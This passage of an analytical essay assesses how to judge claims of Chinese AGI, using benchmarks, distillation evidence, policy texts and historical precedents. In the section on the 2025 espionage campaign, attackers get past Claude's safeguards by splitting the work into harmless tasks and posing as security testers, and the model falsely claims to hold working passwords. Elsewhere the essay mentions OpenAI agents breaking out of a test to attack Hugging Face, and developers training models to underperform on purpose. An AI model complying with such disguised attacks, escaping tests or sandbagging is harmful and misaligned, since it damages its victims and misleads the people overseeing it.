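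| GLM-5.2 | Open and closed, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Open and closed, long cyber attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months | AISI |

AISI compared open models with closed ones, while CAISI compared China with the United States. The two gaps look similar at present because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, but one could change without the other. If Alibaba sold access to a model as good as any American one and kept the weights private, the gap between the countries would close, but open models would be as far behind closed ones as before. AISI's figure of four to seven months therefore measures how far open models lag behind closed ones, not how far China lags behind the United States, although its result for GLM-5.2 does show how far one Chinese model lagged in one field.

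How much a gap of several months matters also depends on how fast the field is moving. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat them. A six-month lag that spans such a jump can make a far bigger difference to what attackers can do than the same lag during slower progress.

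*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the model's launch and before the promised release of its weights. K3's hosting setup limited which tests the two institutes could run. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks in which a model must turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's software into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

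K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target machine, the most serious outcome on this benchmark. The best American models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. With no successes in 41 independent tries, K3's true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, but chance cannot explain a difference this large. On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

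### Why a score can mislead

A model may have seen the test questions, or close copies of them, during training. This can happen unintentionally, because many published tests and their answers are on the internet. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results are consistent with this, since it trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by less on a public test than on two less exposed ones. CAISI scored it at 74% on the public test, which covers programming, five points behind. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites programs in another language, it scored 44%, sixteen points behind. The gap was seventeen points on a set of abstract puzzles that outsiders have mostly not seen.

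These results don't prove that V4 Pro had memorised answers, because the private tests also measure somewhat different skills. But an analyst who hears that a Chinese model has matched the American frontier should ask whether it did so on questions its developer could not have obtained.

Z.ai's claims failed a similar check. The company placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured 41.7% for GLM-5.2 and 60.7% for Opus 4.8 on PortBench. Tests that are too easy conceal such differences. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one mathematics competition and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, and scores so close to the maximum leave almost no room to measure a difference in ability.

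Testers can also make a model look worse than it is if their elicitation is weak. Elicitation means finding the instructions, tools and settings that bring out a model's best performance. It includes the harness, which strongly affected Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai on the mathematics tests, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance and says that it probably underestimates them slightly. A developer might even train its model to underperform on purpose.

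Comparisons between companies' models can mislead when the models are tested at different effort settings. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, notes that Moonshot ran all its benchmarks at the model's maximum effort setting, which typically uses far more computing power per question than American models use in similar tests. This is a reasonable way to find out what K3 can do, but it overstates K3's ability relative to a rival tested at a lower setting.

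Intelligence agencies are more likely to raise a false alarm if test questions have leaked, and to miss a real breakthrough if they elicit a model's abilities poorly. They can reduce both risks by keeping some tests secret and by putting as much expert effort into testing a Chinese model as its own developer would.

### What distillation explains

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies believe the companies have extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, in millions of exchanges since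 late 2024.

The companies allegedly used fake accounts and resellers to hide their identities. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that they spread requests over several providers so that no single provider would see the whole operation. MiniMax reportedly redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release by Anthropic. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies' main conclusion, that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

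The advisory is better evidence of copying than of a real breakthrough. A laboratory whose model was well ahead of every American model would have less to gain from their answers. Distillation transfers abilities that the copied model already has, so it cannot easily explain a Chinese model that solves problems no American model can.

Evidence of distillation does much less to distinguish copying from steady progress, because a laboratory that made most of its progress through its own research might still collect cheap training data from its rivals. Suppose American agencies would catch a laboratory distilling in 95% of cases if copying explained most of its progress, and in 70% if ordinary research did. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.4. If steady progress had seemed two and a half times as likely as copying beforehand, it would still be almost twice as likely afterwards. Analysts also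 need to know how much the distilled data improved the model, which a count of tokens doesn't show.

The agencies allege that Moonshot used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but the dates limit how much Fable could have contributed. Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 on 9 June, five weeks before Moonshot unveiled K3, and K3's training data reportedly ends in early 2026. Fable could therefore have shaped the last stage of K3's training, in which developers refine how a model reasons and answers, but not much of the long first stage, which gives the model most of its knowledge. thezvi similarly judges K3 to be closer to the American frontier in the later stage than in the first.

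Analysts could also check for abilities that distillation could not have copied. American companies make their models refuse many hacking requests, so a model trained mainly on their answers would have few examples of hacking to learn from. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may explain K3's poor cyber results. But the agencies accuse Z.ai of distillation too, and CAISI found that its GLM-5.2 lagged less in cyber than overall. K3's weakness may have another cause, such as trouble with long chains of reasoning.

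The advisory's recommendations could produce better evidence. The agencies advised American companies to give suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them. If the companies do this well and Chinese models still keep pace over the following year, steady progress becomes the better explanation. If Chinese models fall behind, copying becomes the better explanation, though analysts would have to allow for any tightening of chip controls over the same period.

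The advisory may partly repeat earlier evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic had already made similar accusations, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported in April, and the agencies may have relied on those companies' records. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld notes that they presented no direct evidence of state direction. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered requests for comment.

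### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek's rise is the closest precedent for a report of Chinese AGI. The company, owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, which reasons through a problem before answering, in January 2025. DeepSeek claimed that R1 outperformed OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. Within days its app was the most downloaded in over 120 countries, and on 27 January American technology shares fell.

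Much of this was visible in advance. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article that argues for more intelligence work on foreign technology, lists the signs. Chinese media had profiled DeepSeek and its pursuit of AGI since 2023. The research firm SemiAnalysis had written about DeepSeek's abilities, and some Pentagon employees were reportedly using its chatbot by the autumn of 2024. The city of Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, was offering AI developers up to $34 million a year towards computing costs.

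Some of those signs look stronger in hindsight than they were at the time. Many Chinese start-ups talked about AGI, and a city subsidy goes to hundreds of companies, so neither sign singled out DeepSeek. Articles calling its 1,950-square-metre office "massive" would also have been little help in identifying a future leader. DeepSeek's earlier models were better evidence because anyone could test them. The company had put a preview of R1 online in November 2024, two months before the alarm.

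Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations and many American AI developers said that DeepSeek's work surprised them. The Cipher Brief infers that the intelligence community had not warned officials of what the work might mean, but concedes that classified reports may have existed. If analysts knew about the models but failed to explain their importance, collecting more intelligence would not have helped.

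The cost claim caused much of the shock. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 put the cost of training at about $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report stated that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many readers compared it with the entire budgets of American laboratories, which include salaries, failed experiments and chip purchases. Some also applied it to the wrong model. For example, Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* gives "less than $6 million" as the cost of R1.

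The figure itself was credible. At that rate of use, about 2,000 chips could have done the work in two months, and Chinese companies plainly had that many. But it was a mistake to treat the price of one training run as the price of becoming a leading laboratory. In September 2026 the three American agencies also called the figure misleading because it left out the value of distilled data.

How much distillation contributed to R1 is still unclear. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation soon after R1 launched, and the 2026 advisory also links DeepSeek's campaign to R1 and V3. But most of the American models that SecureWorld lists as the campaign's targets, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1 had already alarmed Washington, so they could have helped only with later DeepSeek models. Some versions of GPT-4 came out early enough to have helped with R1.

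Later evidence supported the view that DeepSeek had made good progress but had not overtaken anyone. The published weights let outsiders confirm that R1 was a strong model. But newer American models came out within two weeks, and thezvi estimates that DeepSeek had been roughly eight months behind overall. He attributes much of the reaction to timing and presentation. DeepSeek released R1 at a low point between American releases, offered it in a well-designed free app, and showed users the model's reasoning, which its rivals did not then do. In CAISI's September 2025 tests, DeepSeek trailed American models on almost every benchmark, though some of those models had not existed in January.

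Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* recalls that people widely called DeepSeek's R1 a "Sputnik moment" for American AI. The public was mostly right about how capable the model was, but wrong about what it had cost and who was now ahead. An agency that assessed these claims separately would have found the first easy to confirm, and could have told the president within days that the others did not follow from it.

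### Kimi K3 and the trend line

Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 gave Washington a second chance to react. K3 was the largest open model yet, with 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. It came first on a popular ranking of models that build web pages, and one headline said that China had erased America's lead. But Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that the model had been available for only hours and that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably it did real work.

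K3's fall on the Artificial Analysis index, from third in July to ninth by mid-September, shows how much a ranking depends on release dates. A Chinese laboratory looks closest to the frontier when it launches a model, then appears to fall gradually further behind until its next launch. American laboratories look weakest just before their own releases. Assessments therefore tend to exaggerate China's position in the week of a Chinese launch and understate it just before one.

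Comparing a new model with the trend avoids much of this problem. Analysts can plot the best Chinese models of the past two years by release date and ability, fit a line, and see how far above it the new model lies. A breakthrough should be well above it. thezvi reports that an early, unofficial estimate put K3 exactly on the Chinese trend line of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of many benchmarks, and about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. So K3 was a very good model, but it arrived roughly when expected.

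A trend in the overall index is less useful for spotting an unusual result in one subject. If K3 had matched earlier Chinese models on most tests but solved every task in the browser benchmark, the index would barely have moved. Analysts need a trend for each ability they care about as well as one for the average.

### What a laboratory has not released

Tests of released models set a lower bound on what a laboratory can do. They show that it has at least this much ability, and it may have more. Developers usually finish a model weeks or months before anyone outside can use it, and they may never release some of their best work. The same is true of American companies, so a gap between released models is different from a gap between the best models on each side:

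**internal gap = released gap + American delay − Chinese delay**

Each delay is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. If released Chinese models are six months behind American ones, and American companies hold their models for three months and Chinese companies for one, the real gap is eight months. If the Americans wait one month and a Chinese laboratory waits six, the real gap is only one month. With the same one-month American delay, the Chinese laboratory would be ahead only if it held its best model back for more than seven months. This calculation assumes that both sides move along the same path at a steady speed, so it is of little use for assessing a sudden leap.

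According to thezvi, DeepSeek released R1 as soon as it was usable and fixed its faults in a later version, and this early release made the company look less far behind than it was. A company that gives its models away to win users has a reason to release them quickly. It might delay a release if the government asked it to keep a model secret, or if the model were more valuable in private use than on sale.

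Released models still provide some evidence about hidden ones. A laboratory with a far better internal system could use it to improve its public products and would have commercial reasons to do so. If its releases stay on the old trend line, that is modest evidence against a large hidden lead. But this evidence weakens every month. The July tests of K3 show what Moonshot had finished by early summer, and an October report of a new system would concern work done since then.

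### Effects in the world

AGI should change its owner's behavior even if outsiders can't test it. Those changes are indirect evidence, and most have other possible causes.

The effects of a breakthrough might appear first in cyber operations, because victims can study an attack. The number of skilled people an agency can hire limits what its human teams can do. A capable AI system could let a Chinese agency attack hundreds of well-defended networks at once, or find unknown flaws faster than defenders could repair them. The agency could also do this by hiring more hackers or using somebody else's model, so analysts would look for speed and variety beyond what a known team could manage.

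A laboratory's research output could also be evidence of AGI. A laboratory with AGI could run thousands of experiments without thousands of new researchers, and might start producing better models more often or solving hard problems in unrelated sciences. Outsiders can check some results, such as mathematical proofs, without access to the system. But a correct proof doesn't show what produced it. A Chinese institute could have obtained it from an American model, a very good mathematician, or a Chinese system that excels only at mathematics.

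Demand for computing should also rise, because each additional chip would do valuable work, but rising demand alone is poor evidence. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions within three days of unveiling K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. The product's popularity fully explains that. It would be harder to explain why a company turned away paying customers while its public products were losing users. Such a company would presumably have found a better use for its chips, though that use might only be training its next model.

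Seeing all three effects would be stronger evidence than seeing any one alone, provided that they had separate causes. An improved chatbot could attract customers and use up a data centre's capacity, but it would not by itself produce new browser attacks or useful results in chemistry.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a hacking campaign that looked like what an analyst might expect from advanced Chinese AI. The company said it had detected the campaign in mid-September and had high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

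According to Anthropic, AI did 80 to 90% of the work. It searched networks for weaknesses, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. Human operators stepped in at a few important decisions. At its busiest, the AI made thousands of requests, often several in a second, which no human team could match. The attackers got round the model's safeguards by breaking the work into harmless-looking tasks and claiming to be security company employees testing defences.

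The model was Anthropic's Claude. The campaign therefore showed that a Chinese group could organise AI to carry out espionage, but not whether a Chinese laboratory could build such a model. An investigator who saw only the victims' networks might easily have concluded that the group was using a Chinese model. But rapid, largely automated intrusions by a Chinese group were about as likely with Claude as with an equally good Chinese model, so the likelihood ratio between those explanations was close to 1. Anthropic could tell them apart because it had records of the attackers' requests.

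The hackers' choice of Claude may be slight evidence that China did not have a superior system at the time. State hackers who use an American service risk letting an American company watch them, so they would have had good reason to use a Chinese model if they had one that worked as well. The inference is weak, because a laboratory with a secret model might not share it with a hacking group, and the group might not want to expose it in an operation that victims could discover.

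Anthropic's account also calls for some caution. The company had an interest in showing that its model was powerful and that it was itself vigilant, and it published few of the technical details outside specialists would need to check the account. It admitted that Claude had sometimes claimed to have working passwords that failed, or presented public information as secret. These errors make the operation look less like the work of AGI, regardless of who built the model.

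The same investigation would be harder today because anyone can run an open-weight model on private servers, where no American company keeps a record of the requests. K3's one complete run through "The Last Ones" suggests that such a model could sometimes break into a small, weakly defended network by itself once it had a foothold. An automated attack of that quality would therefore not be evidence of a secret system, or even of a Chinese attacker.

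Analysts facing a new campaign could first ask American companies to search their records for the attackers' requests, then compare the operation with what released models do in tests. Repeated, largely automated attacks on fully updated browsers would stand out, because K3 never took control of the target in its 41 browser tests, even though it started each one with a known flaw. If no American model had been involved and no newer open model could do the same, such attacks would be good evidence of an unreleased Chinese capability in cyber operations, but they would not show that the same system could run a research programme or do most other skilled work.

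## Evidence from policy, people and publications

If a Chinese laboratory keeps its best model secret, outsiders can still read government plans, listen to what managers tell investors, and notice which researchers change jobs or stop publishing. Most of this is evidence of intention (what a government or company is trying to do) rather than capability (what it can do). A government plan can call for a system that engineers cannot build, or leave out one that a company can.

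Evidence that China wants AGI makes it more likely that China has it, because people spend more on what they badly want, but the effect may be small. Suppose a Chinese laboratory would have a 3% chance of having AGI by now if Beijing were pushing hard for it, and a 1% chance if it were not. An analyst who thinks the two policies equally likely would start at 2%, and proof that Beijing is pushing hard would raise that only to 3%. Such proof would be more useful for forecasting the next few years and deciding which institutions to watch.

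How a company uses its computing capacity can also reveal its intentions. If it reserves most of its chips for research while customers wait, it is putting research ahead of serving those customers, whatever its managers say in interviews.

### Whether Beijing is pursuing AGI

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, Johnson (2025) argues that China's government is pursuing AGI. He traces the goal to the 2017 AI plan of the State Council, China's cabinet, which aimed to make China the world's leading AI power by 2030. In 2018 Xi Jinping urged scientists to explore uncharted areas at the frontier of AI. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In August 2025 the State Council set targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035 in its "AI+"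 plan for spreading AI through the economy. Johnson argues that deployment and frontier research support each other, so a focus on factories doesn't show that China is indifferent to AGI.

The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for the development of AGI in April 2023, at least in the usual English translation. Company leaders have been more direct. ChinaTalk quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying "Our destination is AGI" and Moonshot's chief executive as calling AGI the only meaningful goal of the next ten years. Such statements are easy to make and help a start-up recruit staff, but both companies went on to build strong general models, which is consistent with the goal they stated.

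ChinaTalk presented the dispute in early 2025 as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, and judged the sceptic's case stronger. Much of that case concerned money. The government had spent only about $300 million on an earlier AI "megaproject", which it divided among dozens of small research projects. When the industry ministry later offered funding for "AGI", it asked for data centres with just 1,024 AI chips and listed AGI alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. Alibaba, the largest private investor, planned to spend about $17.5 billion a year on computing, while Microsoft had spent $75.6 billion in 2024.

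Official writing since then often supports the sceptic. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), published in the party magazine Hongqi Wengao, Yang Jianlei describes AI as a new "production tool" for industry and concedes that China still depends on others for advanced training chips. In November the Central Party School's newspaper warned local governments against rushing to build computing centres and argued that the market should decide where computing goes, according to etnet's *學習時報：算力供給要避免「一哄而上」* (2026). A government gathering chips for one large project would probably give different advice.

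The small budgets are weaker evidence than they look, because export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy. ChinaTalk's sceptic replied that China had added over a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them among small, underused clusters. That is a better argument, because a determined government could have concentrated the chips.

ChinaTalk also said it would change its view if the government or major investors radically centralised resources while changing their public tone. By the end of 2026 the tone had changed somewhat, but there was no public sign that anyone had centralised resources.

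### One Chinese term with two meanings

Part of the dispute is about translation. The Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* can mean "general" or "general-purpose". So the phrase can describe a machine that matches people at most mental work, or a model that handles many tasks, as any modern chatbot does.

In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) examined hundreds of Chinese documents that use the phrase and found that it generally refers to more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of, match or exceed human ability. A few months after the Politburo's 2023 statement, an article in the party newspaper *People's Daily* explained the term by contrasting general-purpose AI with specialised AI. ChinaTalk's sceptic took this as a sign that the leaders had chatbots in mind.

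The modest reading became harder to defend in March 2026, when the government's new Five-Year Plan called for exploring paths towards *tongyong rengong zhineng* and, separately, for promoting general-purpose large models. Qian concludes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the plan's drafters now mean AGI in something like the English sense. She also notes that the term is missing from the plan's executive summary, and calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that it is close.

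The plan supports Johnson's conclusion but weakens some of his evidence. He treats an industry ministry meeting in June 2025 as a sign that AGI had entered national industrial strategy, but the passage he quotes is about general large models, which the plan lists separately from AGI. He also writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the Chinese term for AGI, but the phrase he quotes from the 2017 plan contains it.

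Writers sometimes remove the ambiguity by using the Latin letters "AGI", though this clue may be missing in speech. Fan (2026), a researcher at an industry ministry centre, puts them after the Chinese term in *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能*, which argues that society needs AGI only if people can trace and control what it does. Alibaba's chief executive also used the Latin letters when he called AGI a certainty.

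In the earlier example, the Hangzhou engineer's report had a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose he spoke Chinese and used a phrase that engineers would often use for an ordinary general-purpose model too. If that raised the chance of a false report from 10% to 25%, the ratio would fall to 1.6. An official who reads only "AGI" in an English summary cannot make this correction, so collectors should keep the original words in the report and ask the source which tasks the system performs.

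### The *Qiushi* warning and talk of self-improvement

On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, the party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* published a warning about advanced AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the article described an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on this risk in such an authoritative outlet. The translation of "intelligence explosion" is uncertain, because some Chinese readers understand the phrase as a looser "burst" of intelligence.

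The article is good evidence that people close to the leadership take very powerful AI seriously, but poor evidence that China has built any. *Qiushi*'s website had already run a commentary on the danger of losing control of AI in July, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face (Zhong, 2026, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*). That American accident and an approaching summit explain the November article without any secret breakthrough. The article may also express only the journal's view, and it did not call for slower development.

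Laboratory leaders have begun to speak openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu (Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Earlier, in June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese developers as trying to catch up with American ones in this field.

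Zhipu's other statements suggest the gap remains. Its founder, Tang Jie, acknowledged in August that China still trailed the world's leaders, according to Guangming Online's *坚定不移探索通用人工智能发展的中国道路* (2026). etnet's *智譜(02513):中國大模型相對美國機會更多，於未來兩年突圍* (2026) reported that on 27 November the company's board secretary predicted a breakthrough within 24 months, and perhaps a lead over foreign models. An executive who tells investors to expect a breakthrough within two years presumably doesn't think the company already has one, though a board secretary might not know about a secret project.

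Specific claims about automated research deserve more attention than the slogans. MiniMax said in February that AI wrote 80% of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, claimed in September 2025 that its system had discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian notes that neither organisation used the phrase "recursive self-improvement", so an analyst searching for those words would have missed both. The claims also need testing, because people can still choose every experiment at a company where AI writes most of the code, and 100 new designs would matter little if none performed better than existing ones.

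### How CSET searched Chinese research

Scientific papers are harder to inflate than speeches, because other researchers can check them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined papers from 2018 to 2022, in Chinese and English, to test whether China's stated interest in general AI was genuine. Most of the AI papers described routine applications, but a significant number concerned technologies that might lead to AGI. A broad range of researchers worked on these technologies, with the greatest concentration around Beijing. Foreign contributions supported the work but were not its main driver.

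CSET reasonably concluded that the research effort was real, but how large it looks depends on what counts as a precursor to AGI. Nobody knows which methods lead to AGI, and a researcher can spend a career on brain-inspired computing without trying to build it. Papers are also better evidence of what universities do than of what a company such as DeepSeek does.

Hannas and colleagues had earlier designed a "watchboard", a set of indicators that analysts check regularly for signs of change. They started with about 30 organisations working on mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired AI or direct links between brains and computers. They chose these for their standing, achievements, published research and declared aims. They then built a database that other researchers could extend, covering people, institutions and projects, with lists of indicators and keywords.

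The survey behind the watchboard did find ambitious work. In June 2021 Alibaba's research academy announced a model with a trillion parameters and the goal of leading the world in AGI. Five months later it announced one with ten trillion. An alarm set at ten trillion parameters would have gone off in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Yet Kimi K3, a far more capable model, has only 2.8 trillion parameters. The alarm would have measured ambition, which turned out to be a poor guide to ability.

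A list of known institutions also goes out of date. DeepSeek and Moonshot both started in 2023, after Hannas and colleagues had published their list. They admitted that they might have overlooked a transformative development in a provincial laboratory or "hiding in plain sight". A watchboard would need to track new companies, unusual chip purchases and groups of researchers who leave their jobs together, as well as the organisations already on it.

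### Flyorov and the missing papers

A lack of publications can be evidence of secret work. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to his work on uranium. He found no response, and noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that makes a bomb possible. He inferred that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

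Flyorov was right, and his evidence was stronger than one laboratory's silence would have been. Physicists at rival universities normally compete to publish first, so when many of them stop publishing on a promising subject at the same time, it is unlikely to be a coincidence. Stalin's government did not have to rely on this inference alone, because Soviet spies had already obtained British documents on the bomb.

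But Flyorov could infer only intention from the silence. American physicists had agreed to withhold fission papers in 1940, mainly because they feared helping Germany, when the United States had no large bomb project. The country did not have a working reactor until December 1942 or a bomb until 1945. If Flyorov had concluded from the missing papers that America already had the weapon, he would have been wrong by three years.

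A Chinese company has many innocent reasons to stop publishing. It may want to keep a useful method from competitors or prepare a patent application. Its best writers may have left, or the research may have failed. A company on an American trade blacklist, as Zhipu has been since January 2025, has reason to say less about its chips, as does one the US government accuses of distillation about its data. American companies have also disclosed less. OpenAI withheld the size and training methods of GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety.

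If US analysts find fewer Chinese papers, they might also have lost access to papers that are still being published. In 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, restricted foreign access to part of its collection.

The pattern of silence across laboratories can help separate these explanations. In the earlier example, a laboratory without a breakthrough had a 25% chance of ceasing to publish. If five such laboratories decided independently, the chance that all five would stop is about 0.1%. Silence from all five would therefore point to a common cause, but that cause could be a new secrecy rule or a warning about American spies. Chinese researchers are still publishing on AI self-improvement, the most sensitive subject. On 10 September 2026 a group posted a paper proposing five levels of it, according to UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*. Outside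 experts doubted that the paper offered a practical route, but its publication is modest evidence against a general ban on discussing such work.

### Travel limits and changes of job

A government that values a secret will try to control the people who know it. In February 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The next month, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely because the company's owner was holding their passports.

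CAISI's tests that September showed no sign of the breakthrough that these limits might have suggested. Beijing had more ordinary reasons to keep researchers at home, fearing that they would reveal confidential information or that American authorities might arrest them and use them in negotiations. New travel limits on a company that has just become famous are therefore weak evidence of what it has in its laboratory. Limits on the staff of an obscure company would be stronger evidence, because fame could not explain them.

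Moves into state institutes are also ambiguous. Zhu Songchun (朱松纯) left the University of California, Los Angeles, to found the Beijing general AI institute in 2020. His public move showed that the government supported his research, but the best-known Chinese models of 2026 came from companies. It would be stranger if chip specialists, data engineers and model designers left several rival companies within a few months, named no new employer and all settled in the same town.

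People can leave traces of such a move without meaning to. When the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam was preparing to join the Manhattan Project, he borrowed a guidebook to New Mexico from his university library. On the borrowing slip he found the names of colleagues who had recently disappeared. He could tell from the slip where they had gone, but not whether the atomic bomb would work.

### The secret lithography project

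China has no known central AGI project, which some cite as a reason to doubt that Beijing is pursuing AGI, but this is not decisive because such a project could be secret. In December 2025, Reuters, drawing heavily on unnamed sources, reported a secret Chinese effort to build an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which uses light of very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells such machines, and export controls keep them out of China.

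According to Reuters, a team that included former ASML engineers completed a prototype in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. Huawei coordinated a nationwide network of companies and state institutes. Some recruits worked under false names, and some staff slept at work with limited phone access. Reuters' sources compared the effort to the Manhattan Project.

If the account is accurate, the Chinese state can concentrate scarce specialists on one technical goal and keep the work hidden for years. Its public statements in favour of restraint are also a poor guide to what it does in secret. ChinaTalk's sceptic quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang rejecting "unrestrained international competition", but Ding also leads the party commission responsible for science and technology, including the chip strategy to which Reuters linked the machine.

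The lithography project is a weaker guide to how Beijing would pursue AGI. Its engineers were trying to reproduce an existing machine, using parts from older ASML equipment and help from colleagues who had worked on the original. Officials could divide the job among institutes because they knew what the finished machine had to do. Nobody has a finished AGI to copy, and China's AI talent works mostly for competing private companies.

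Reuters also found that the prototype produced the right light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. A spy's report in 2025 that "the machine works" would have been accurate about the light but badly misleading about chip production.

### Mirror-imaging and the cybernetics alarm

Analysts often fill gaps in their knowledge by assuming that a rival thinks and organises as they would, which intelligence officers call mirror-imaging. American analysts may be doing this when they expect a secret Chinese AGI effort to look like Los Alamos, or when they assume that Chinese engineers who automate their research will announce it in the same terms Silicon Valley uses.

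American alarm about Soviet cybernetics in the early 1960s is a useful test of the idea. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations. Stalin's propagandists had condemned it, but in 1961 the Communist Party endorsed it as a tool for building communism, and Soviet scientists proposed a national computer network to manage the economy. The CIA set up a group to study the subject. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger Jr., an adviser to President Kennedy, warned that the Soviet Union might have a radically new production technology by 1970, run by self-teaching computers. He wrote that "we are finished" if Americans went on neglecting cybernetics.

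The Americans were right that the Soviet commitment was real, but they inferred far too much capability from it. The national network was never built. In *InterNyet* (2008), the historian Slava Gerovitch describes how ministries fought to keep control of their own information and built separate systems that often could not work together.

Mirror-imaging explains only part of this mistake. American analysts had seen their own government spend large sums on air defence and get working computer networks, and may have expected Moscow to do the same. But Schlesinger's fear depended equally on the belief that a planned economy could adopt computers all at once, while American companies would adopt them separately. Assuming that a rival is alarmingly efficient can mislead analysts as badly as assuming that it is like their own country. Johnson's picture of a state-directed Chinese AI system carries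 the same risk, because he relies heavily on plans and official statements, which describe how officials want the system to work.

Once the party approved of cybernetics, Soviet researchers in biology, economics and linguistics used the word to win support for work they already wanted to do. Qian finds something similar in China, where state-backed laboratories present AGI research as part of the AI+ programme. Local governments also run "general AI" competitions that reward practical applications, including one in Anhui province with over 300 teams. Counting only projects labelled as general AI would therefore include some that aren't AGI research and miss some serious work under other labels.

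### Looking for a Chinese Manhattan Project

Analysts can sensibly look for a Chinese Manhattan Project as long as they treat it as one possibility among several. The lithography project shows that Beijing can organise work in that way, and China's nuclear weapons programme is an older precedent. But failing to find a secret, centralised project would not show that China has no serious AGI effort. The United States does not pursue AGI that way either, since its leading systems come from competing companies.

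Chinese researchers may also have a different goal from American ones. Qian finds that many expect AGI to need a body, so that it can learn by acting in the physical world and use the results to improve itself. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly reports that industry constraints and Beijing's priorities are pushing developers in other directions. Qian may overstate the difference, since she also finds that the leading start-ups, like American laboratories, are investing heavily in coding agents. The table sets out four ways China might organise the work.

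| Form of the effort | What outsiders might notice | Why they might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| One secret state project | Specialists leave rival companies for one place, and several companies lose chips at once | The state moves people slowly and uses existing data centres |
| One company under state protection | Travel limits, cheap loans and delayed releases | It looks like ordinary support for a successful start-up |
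| Several competing companies | Faster experiments and more frequent model improvements | Managers describe the work as software engineering |
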